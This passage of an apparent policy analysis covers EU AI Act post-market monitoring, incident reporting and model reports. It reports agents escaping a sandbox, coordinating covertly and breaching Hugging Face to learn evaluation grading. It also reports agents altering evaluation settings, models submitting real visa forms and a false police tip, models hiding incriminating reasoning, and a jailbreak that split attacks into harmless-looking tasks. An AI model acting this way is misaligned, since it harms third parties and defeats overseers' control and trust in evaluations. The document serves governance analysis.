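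The new deadline falls three months before the rules for Annex III systems apply, so providers will need to draft their plans without the guidance. They also have little settled practice to copy. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring released AI, reviewed the literature, and found repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

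Several sources offer partial templates for monitoring. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's documentation requirements into questions for makers of hiring tools. IPN's *MDCG 2025-10* summarises EU guidance on medical devices, whose makers have long had to monitor their products. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) suggests that developers track changes in the algorithm's behaviour and the system's stability, while hospitals and other adopters check safety in their own work.

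A plan also has to define which system it covers. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital triage tool that its provider retrains overnight for about a month during a disease outbreak. The tool's explanations stop being useful and many clinicians consider it a different system, but a plan that tracked only accuracy would miss the change because accuracy remains stable.

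The Act does not list the plan's contents. In the table, "law" marks duties in Article 72 that the plan has to make possible, and "advice" marks everything else.

| What the plan should explain | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How the provider will collect, document and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime | Law | Article 72(2) |
| How the data will show whether the system still meets Articles 8 to 15 | Law | Article 72(2) |
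| How the provider will analyse interaction with other AI systems, where relevant | Law | Article 72(2) |
| How it will detect changes in the input data, falling performance and new risks | Advice | *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* |
| How it will use feedback from deployers, users and incident reports | Advice | *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* |
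| The method for each data source, and the steps from collection to analysis and action | Advice, borrowed from medical devices | IPN |
| Which checks fall to the provider and which to the deployer | Advice | *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* |
| Which versions and configurations the plan covers, and which changes require a new baseline | Advice | Follows from Ferrario's triage example |
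| How much use the provider samples, how often its detection software errs, and what result triggers action | Advice | Follows from the calculation below |

### How a monitor can miss 100 failures

Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations and a product handles 10 million conversations a month. The failure then happens about 100 times a month. If a monitor samples 1% of conversations at random and detects 80% of the failures in its sample, its chance of catching any particular failure is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.8%. On average, it catches 0.8 of the 100 failures. The chance that it catches none in a given month is (1 − 0.008)^100, or about 45%.

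A month without a detection is therefore weak evidence. By the same reasoning as for a clean test result, it is compatible at 95% confidence with up to about 375 failures that month. The provider would need to sample about 3.7% of conversations to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 100 failures.

Sampling more conversations also produces more false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, a 3.7% sample would produce about 370 false alarms a month alongside three real failures. Someone has to review every flagged conversation, and a tired reviewer may dismiss the real failures.

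Knowing what to look for helps far more than taking a larger sample. Suppose the provider builds a filter from its red team's findings, one that takes little compute, and runs it over all 10 million conversations. The filter selects 100,000 conversations, as many as the 1% sample, but these include 70 of the 100 failures. If the monitor again detects 80% of those, it catches 56. However, the filter may do no better than chance on a kind of failure that nobody foresaw, so a provider also needs some random sampling.

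These figures assume that the monitor has the same chance of catching each failure. If one person causes all 100 failures and the provider samples 1% of users instead of conversations, it has a 99% chance of missing that person. Sampling conversations gives a better chance of seeing one of the failures, but the reviewer may not realise that it belongs to a pattern. The file should therefore record how the provider chose the sample, as well as the sample's size.

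### Logs

Logs can reveal failures that no user noticed or reported. An agent's logs need to include its tool actions as well as its messages. Logs can also show that a test was misleading. Hsu and Arnesen compared OpenAI's tests with similar real use and found that the models behaved better in real use.

The Code's recital on incidents warns that relevant information is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten by the time a provider learns of an incident. The same problem arises with high-risk systems, because providers generally have to keep automatic logs for only six months. An applicant who learns a year later that a tool treated her unfairly may find that the evidence is gone. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the AI Office can order companies to retain relevant data for the AI systems it supervises, but this does not recover data that a company has already deleted.

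Some evidence is visible only to the provider. The Code's examples include monitoring a model's hidden reasoning when outsiders cannot download the model. An auditor who needs that evidence has to get it from the provider or through evaluators with special access.

### User reports

Users can notice a problem that the provider did not test for. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Automated evaluations and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. After watching user feedback and other early signals over the weekend, OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It later acknowledged that it had no specific pre-release test for this behaviour and said it would add one.

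The weakness was easy to see, and hundreds of millions of people used the product. Other failures produce few reports or none. A person who gets a model to help with a crime has no reason to complain, and a rejected job applicant rarely sees how the software ranked anyone else. The number of reports also depends on how easy the provider makes reporting, so a fall may only mean that reporting has become harder.

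People can also complain directly to the authorities. Article 85 lets anyone who believes a provider has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, and Article 89 lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about its provider. The authorities may therefore have many complaints about a provider that has received few itself.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find specified weaknesses. Unlike a red-team exercise with a fixed end date, a bounty can stay open for as long as the provider sells the product, so it can pick up attacks that people invent after release.

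Anthropic's tests of its filters show why it matters how long a test runs and who takes part. In its public demonstration, no one fully succeeded until the last two days, and experts who were not part of a later bounty found universal jailbreaks that its participants had missed. Gray Swan's latest competition is closer to post-market monitoring because it targets agents in the form that companies sell.

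If a bounty programme receives no valid reports, the product may be hard to attack, the prize may be too small, or the best attackers may prefer to use or sell what they find. The file should therefore record the prize, the rules, the number of active participants and the reports the provider rejected. It should also give the time from each valid report to a tested fix, to show whether the provider acts on the reports.

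### Misuse investigations

Some misuse is visible only when investigators connect many conversations or accounts. In November 2025, Anthropic described a cyber-espionage campaign that had used Claude against about 30 organisations and breached a few of them. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the work. The company detected the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days mapping it and banning accounts as it found them.

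The attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was helping a legitimate security company with defensive testing. A monitor that judged each conversation separately could have missed the pattern. Red teams can test for this weakness by splitting a forbidden task across several accounts and checking whether the provider's monitoring links the accounts.

The company took ten days to respond after detecting the campaign. A regulator also needs to know how long the attackers had been active before detection. Providers should record both periods for every case, because a fast response is much less reassuring if it follows months of undetected misuse.

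Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations fall into seven areas, including surveillance, fraud, weapons development and biological misuse. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps* that the attackers in one operation were looking for things like passwords and access keys. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*, notes links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

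Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel cases, so nobody can estimate from them how common misuse is. Only one case involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos models, and it concerned illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. This could mean that these models' safeguards work better, that fewer people had access to them, or that their misuse was harder to detect. A reader could choose between these explanations only if a compliance file included the number of investigations, how each one began and how many accounts the provider examined.

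Anthropic says it used the cases to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other companies. An auditor can check the first claim by asking which tests Anthropic added after each case and whether the current model passes them.

### Outside researchers

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to a model after its release. This access must cover the most capable version on the market, its reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must also publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. The exception for "similarly safe or safer" models applies here too.

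Signatories also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators, which would presumably cover lawsuits and closed accounts. In return, the evaluators must not:

- deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- misuse confidential user data;
- use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public;
- use their findings to threaten anyone.

They must also follow the provider's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after the provider learns of the findings, except in rare cases such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The six-week limit gives a provider time to fix many weaknesses and prevents it from withholding an embarrassing result indefinitely.

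The protection appears to cover only evaluators the provider has given access to, so a researcher whose application fails, or who finds a jailbreak with an ordinary account, may have no protection under the Code. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower law to breaches of the Act, but that law mainly protects people who learn of a breach through their work. The Code's chairs called for a dedicated whistleblowing channel at the AI Office in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and the Office opened one in November 2025.

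Outsiders have found weaknesses in released models. FAR.AI, for example, found cheap jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A provider that learns of such a result should try to reproduce it on the version now on sale, even if it disagrees with the method.

### Privacy and data that deployers hold

The duty to monitor does not override privacy law. Under the amended Article 2(7), EU law on personal data and confidential communications applies to data that companies process under the Act. Reading users' conversations to look for misuse may be high-risk processing under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which would require the provider to assess the impact beforehand. The Code suggests privacy-preserving logs and analysis of metadata (information about a conversation, such as its time and length). These methods intrude less but can miss failures visible only in the text.

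Privacy limits also make sampling less likely to detect failures. If customers responsible for 30% of conversations do not let the provider examine those conversations, the expected number of detections falls from 0.8 to 0.56, and the chance of seeing none rises to about 57%. This assumes that failures are equally common among those customers, which may not hold, because someone who plans to misuse a model may well prefer a service that keeps no records.

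Fairness is especially hard to monitor. To learn whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic group, its provider needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR protects as sensitive data. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) argues that the Act's exception for detecting bias does not extend to monitoring a system's outputs after release, so the provider must find a legal basis in the GDPR alone. The Omnibus has since put the exception in a new Article 4a, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says the provision for high-risk systems is unchanged, so the argument probably still holds.

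The paper proposes multi-party computation, which lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. In a simple version, each employer splits the number of minority applicants it has hired into three random-looking numbers that add up to the true figure, and sends one to each of three separate servers. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and the three totals add up to the number for all employers. Each employer's figure stays hidden as long as the servers do not pool their data. If the employers do the same for the number of applicants and hires in every group, the toolmaker can calculate each group's hiring rate.

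The technique does not help if employers never collected the data or refuse to take part. Under Article 72, deployers "may" provide data but do not have to. Article 26 will require them to monitor high-risk systems and inform the provider where relevant, but the Omnibus postponed that part of the Act. A toolmaker should therefore write data-sharing into its contracts, including which outcomes employers will report and how often. The Act also exempts police forces' sensitive operational data, so the maker of a police system may know least about some of its riskiest uses.

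When one company builds on another's model, the evidence is even more scattered. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes data on how companies integrate and use a model, data on how people use the finished application, and data on impacts and incidents. For a hiring tool built on a licensed model, the model's provider may have the integration data, the toolmaker the application data, and employers or rejected applicants the data on impacts and incidents. Each could find nothing wrong in its own records.

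Deployers can also change a system without telling its provider. In Ferrario's triage example, the provider has sold the tool to 12 institutions, and hospital engineers make their own modifications. Good monitoring data from one hospital would then be weak evidence about the other 11, unless the provider knows that they use the same configuration.

### Models that anyone can download

If a provider publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run the model on their own computers. The provider receives no logs from those copies and cannot suspend their users or force them to install a safer version. It may still log use of the model on its own service, but users who want to avoid monitoring will choose a private copy.

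The provider then has to rely on traces that others leave in public. The Code's suggestions include monitoring forums, software repositories and known malware. Developers can also embed identifiable patterns in a model's outputs so that investigators can trace them to the model, though even a reliable pattern would not necessarily identify the person using it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* treats how to standardise such techniques and balance them against privacy as an open question.

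Outside researchers can test downloadable models for as long as they like without the provider's permission. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. Such tests can show what a model can do, but not how often people misuse it.

A provider can postpone the decision to publish a model's weights. Measure 5.1 of the Code gives the example of withholding the weights at first and widening access gradually based on monitoring. The provider could run the model on its own servers for several months, investigate any failures, and publish the weights only if the remaining risk is acceptable without its filters or account bans. If the provider publishes the weights on the first day, its pre-release tests have to support almost the whole case for safety, including tests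 in which attackers retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

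## Serious-incident reports and the Hugging Face case

Providers must report some of what they learn from monitoring to a regulator within days. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, so it is harder to dismiss than a test result. But a provider files a report only if someone notices the event, connects it to the AI product and decides it is serious enough to report.

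### What providers must report, and how fast

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
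- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the Commission's draft guidance also counts indirect harm. A hiring tool that ranks applicants unfairly can therefore cause a serious incident even though an employer makes the final decision.

Article 73 sets deadlines in days for providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice sets deadlines in days for providers that have signed the Code.

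| | High-risk systems: Article 73 | Models with systemic risk: Commitment 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement (a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states) | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |
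| Start of the deadline | When the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident | When the provider learns that its model was involved |
| Recipient | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Follow-up | A complete report, if the first was incomplete | Updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that |

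Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, these deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. Because the deadline can start when a deployer learns of the incident, a provider whose customer waits ten days to tell it may have only five left to report. Contracts with employers should therefore require them to tell the provider about incidents at once.

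Article 73 requires some providers to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. These are makers of AI medical devices, and providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

### What a report must contain

A first report under Article 73 may be incomplete. The Commission's draft form, *Reporting Template* (2025), has the provider state how many users the incident affected, how it has responded, what it has found so far and what it still plans to investigate. The final report must include the provider's view of the root cause.

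The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Software companies often diagnose a fault by changing the system until the fault disappears, so they should save a complete copy of the system, its settings and its logs before they start. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

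A signatory's first report under the Code covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, and the response. The root-cause analysis can follow later. It must cover any safeguards that failed or were circumvented, so it is the most useful part for judging earlier tests. Signatories may group similar incidents and must keep their records for at least five years, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

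### The Commission's guidance is still a draft

The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It does not appear to have issued a final version since. The announcement gives August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty, but the Omnibus has made that date doubtful in practice.

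The draft guidance narrows the most open-ended of the four harms, breaches of fundamental-rights law. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, such a breach is reportable only if it interferes significantly with people's rights on a large scale. The examples include discriminatory recruitment software. A hiring tool that marks down older applicants at hundreds of employers would probably cause a serious incident, but an applicant who tricks the tool with hidden text probably would not.

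Discrimination of that kind shows up only in aggregate figures, so there is no obvious moment when the toolmaker learns of it. The toolmaker should decide in advance which analysis, and what size of difference between groups, will count as learning of an incident and start the 15-day reporting period.

Tech Policy Press's *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticizes the draft for assuming a single agent and a single occurrence, when some of the most serious risks come from interactions between AI systems. The draft covers high-risk systems, but the best-known incident of 2026 shows why this criticism matters for any reporting form.

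### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed a serious breach of its systems and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its agents had carried out the attack.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI test of how well the company's models could carry out cyberattacks. The test used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. Staff had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to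 the test.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its findings in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than stealing the answers. Knowledge of the scoring could help a model on every test that uses the same method, not just the one that stolen answers would spoil.

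The problem continued after Hugging Face's announcement. According to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), on 19 July five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. It also notes that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The first public account and METR's findings differ on the agents' goals, which is a good argument for requiring such an investigation.

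In July, Arnold and Llerena listed facts that OpenAI had not yet made public, such as how it detected the breach, how long detection took, how quickly it warned those affected, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. A useful incident report would include all of these.

### What OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September 2026, confirms this but does not give the date or contents of the report.

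The Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by 21 July, so the report was due by 26 July, or earlier if the company had made the connection before its public statement. To check whether OpenAI met the deadline, an auditor would need the date of the report and internal records of when staff first suspected their own agents.

OpenAI reported the breach, but this does not prove that it had to. According to a recital in the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a company to report a doubtful case.

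### Whether the duty covers tests and unreleased models

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required a report of the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue in Lawfare (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026) that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes the opposite view of the Act's scope. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as telling Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also called it a stretch to treat an agent that escapes from a test as a product its developer has put into service.

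Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before release, which supports Scannell. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for trials that a provider sets up outside the laboratory to gather data, and nobody at OpenAI had planned for the agents to leave the sandbox.

An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. The comparison explains why a regulator would want this power, but it does not show which provision of the Act grants it.

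The Commission took a broader position when it told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model that a company is still testing. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. The Commission's reading is easier to apply to a model that eventually goes on sale than to one that never does, since the provider of a model on sale has to account for risks that arose earlier.

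The argument for a duty to report is simpler for GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears to have been on the market already. Arnold and Llerena describe only the other model as unreleased, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls Sol OpenAI's flagship. Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model goes on the market, so it should not cover further tests of a model already on the market. Article 55 also makes no exception for incidents that begin on the provider's own computers.

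However, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI mainly blamed an internal research model it had never released. OpenAI could also argue that the tested version of Sol, without its filters, was not the product on sale. That argument is weak for a signatory to the Code, which expects providers to evaluate the version with the fewest safeguards.

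Sol's part in the attack probably made the incident reportable. If the unreleased model had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would be much weaker. An unreleased model could easily act alone in a future incident, because developers test their newest models before they sell them. The Commission has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information and is preparing formal investigations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It may therefore soon have to defend its reading.

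Developers also use unreleased models internally, for example to write code. Under recital 97, the Act's duties for models should not apply to those used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps to run a commercial chatbot could fall outside this exemption, as could one that exposes strangers' personal data. Still, a model outside the exemption is not necessarily on the market.

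### Which of the listed harms occurred

Even if the Act applied, the breach would be a serious incident only if it caused one of the four harms in Article 3(49). It injured nobody, and a platform for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure under the Act. The breach may have violated data-protection law if the agents reached personal data. It may also have caused serious harm to property if the damage and repair costs were large enough, but Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited.

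The case is much clearer under the Code, because the Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately and the agents broke into another company's systems. As a signatory, OpenAI had committed to reporting such a breach within five days. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, could argue that only the Act's four harms count.

Some American laws set a higher threshold for reporting. Arnold and Llerena write that California, New York and Illinois share four categories of reportable incident, three of which require actual injury or damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to GovAI, Californian officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold.

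### RubyGems and the German wiki

In September 2026, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a registry of software packages, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempt. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report.

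Soares treats the missing report as one the Act required. Whether the Act did require it depends on what the agents did. If OpenAI's account is right, nobody seems to have suffered any of the listed harms. If the agents tried to exploit the flaw and failed, the event was a near miss, a category the Act does not have.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code requires signatories to consider near misses when they identify risks, and that a near miss can oblige them to reassess their safety framework or update the Model Report. Even if OpenAI was right not to report the RubyGems incident, it would therefore have been wrong to leave it out of its own risk assessment.

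News reports disagree about whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents turned a dormant German wiki into a message board. Hennis writes that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had reported it, and The Next Web reports the same. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not. Both versions appear to come from the same Commission statement, so the conflict may be a misunderstanding.

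Hennis doubts that the wiki incident met the Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and there was no obvious serious damage. If OpenAI did report it but did not report the RubyGems incident, a regulator who counted only formal reports would have a poor idea of which incidents mattered most.

### Anthropic's disclosures and the time to detection

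Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that a Claude model had reached the internet during cybersecurity testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google reported a similar incident with a Gemini model in September. These incidents raise the same legal questions as the Hugging Face case.

In October, Anthropic disclosed a different kind of incident, in which models took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

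In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (both October 2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who revealed it |
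|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May 2026 | September 2026 | Independent security researchers |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August 2026 | October 2026 | Anthropic |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July 2026 | October 2026 | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 16 July 2026, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

The table shows when incidents became public, and a company may have known earlier. But the visa applications in August suggest that Anthropic had not noticed the ones in May, or had not fixed the cause. Neither the applications nor the tip clearly caused one of the harms in Article 3(49), so they were probably not reportable in the EU, regardless of the dispute over testing.

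The deadlines do little to speed up detection because they start when the provider becomes aware of an incident. A provider that takes two months to notice an incident can still report it on time. An auditor should therefore ask when the incident happened, as well as when the provider discovered and reported it. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after such incidents.

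### What an incident proves about earlier tests

An incident refutes only the safety claims it contradicts. The Hugging Face breach refuted any claim that OpenAI's sandbox could contain these agents. It did not show that the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would attack a company at a customer's request, because OpenAI had switched off the filters.

In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames such failures on faulty test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented, rather than on models outsmarting their operators. A faulty environment explains how the agents escaped, but not why hundreds of them then attacked another company. A few months earlier, METR had reported that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. A provider planning a cyber test in July therefore had reason to treat an escape attempt as foreseeable.

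The breach also casts doubt on the evaluation. If agents learned how OpenAI scored a test or obtained the answers, their scores no longer measure ability. After such an incident, a provider has to find out which other runs used the same environment or grading code, then repeat those runs or withdraw their results from the file.

Suppose a pre-release test of a hiring tool found no difference between age groups, but an employer later discovers that the tool marks down older applicants. The test may have used unrepresentative CVs, an update may have changed the tool after the test, or the employer may have configured the tool in a way its maker never tried. The root-cause analysis should establish which of these happened, because only unrepresentative CVs would mean the original test was flawed.

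A lack of reports supports a safety claim only if the provider would probably have noticed and reported an incident. Suppose a product causes five independent serious incidents in a year, and the provider detects each with a probability of 30% and reports 80% of those it detects. Each incident has a 24% chance of being reported, so the chance of no reports all year is 0.76^5, or about 25%, which makes a year without reports weak evidence of safety. If the provider detected 90% of incidents, the chance of no reports would fall to about 0.2%, and a year without them would be strong evidence.

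A provider can estimate its detection rate by staging harmless incidents without warning the monitoring team. For example, a test agent could try to contact a forbidden address that the provider controls. The provider should record in the file how many of these incidents the team noticed and how long it took. If the team notices all ten of ten staged incidents, the provider can be 95% confident that it would catch at least about 74% of similar incidents. This estimate does not apply to kinds of incident that were not staged.

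## The report a frontier-model provider files with the AI Office

Before releasing a general-purpose model with systemic risk, a provider has to use its test results, outside reviews, monitoring data and incident records to argue that the risks are acceptable. A signatory of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* makes that argument in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office.

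The Model Report applies the rules in the Safety and Security Framework, a separate document that covers all the provider's models. The Framework explains how the provider assesses systemic risks, when it repeats its tests and how much risk it accepts. The provider must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. It may change the Framework but must record each change with the reason, a version number and the date. An auditor should compare those dates with the dates of the tests, because a provider could relax its rules after seeing a bad result.

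### What the Model Report contains

**Measure 7.1** requires the provider to describe the model's architecture, training, capabilities and tendencies, and how people use it or will use it. This includes any use of the model to develop, supervise or test other models. The provider must also supply the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation), the principles the model should follow, and the topics on which it should refuse.

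The report must describe each version of a model separately, including differences in risk and safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Only Fable, the form for general use, has the additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a test of those safeguards is not evidence that Mythos is safe.

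**Measure 7.2** covers the report's central argument. The provider must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, describe how it decided to go ahead, and say whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

**Measure 7.3** covers most of the evidence. The provider describes how it identified the risks, how each could lead to harm, and how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be as simple as "probability: unlikely, impact: high". The provider must also compare the risk from the model at its most capable with the risk once safeguards are in place, which shows how much the provider's safety argument depends on the safeguards.

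The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, so a provider cannot leave out a relevant test because it went badly. For each evaluation, the provider explains the tasks, the scoring and how it elicited the model's capabilities, and compares the scores with those of other model versions and, where applicable, humans. The provider decides which results are relevant, so an auditor should ask for a list of every test the provider ran.

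The provider must add at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. With five samples, the AI Office can spot a badly designed task or a judge that is often wrong, but it will rarely see an uncommon failure. If 2% of attacks in a red-team test succeeded, five random samples have a 90% chance of containing no successful attack. The AI Office would need about 149 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The Code partly solves this problem by requiring the provider to include any individual run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and to send many more random samples if the AI Office asks.

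The same measure covers safeguards, their limitations and the security that protects the model from theft. The provider must name the attackers its security should stop, including outside groups that the Code compares to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The provider also describes in general terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

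**Measure 7.4** requires available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, without implying that the provider agrees with them.

**Measure 7.5** concerns developments that could make the Code's methods less effective, such as a model whose reasoning is harder for people to read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The AI Office needs to know about such a change if the provider's argument for release relies on reading the model's reasoning.

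**Measure 7.6** requires the provider to update the report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. Examples include a serious incident or near miss, access to new tools, a change in how people use the model, and better test methods that cast doubt on earlier results. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk.

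**Measure 7.7** requires providers to give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. Providers must send updates within five business days of their approval. A provider acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately supplies an interim version with the information from Measures 7.2 and 7.5. The AI Office may therefore have the provider's argument without the test results behind it for about three weeks after release.

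### How risk tiers and safety margins lead to a decision

A test score alone does not show whether a risk is acceptable, so Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define risk tiers for each of the Code's four named risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though they may also take account of its tendencies or of risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, to leave room for more dangerous models. In its Framework, each signatory then describes the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

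The provider must also apply a safety margin, which in practice means acting before a measured result reaches the threshold. The margin is needed because the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have missed something it can already do, and attackers may get around the safeguards. The Code does not say how large the margin should be.

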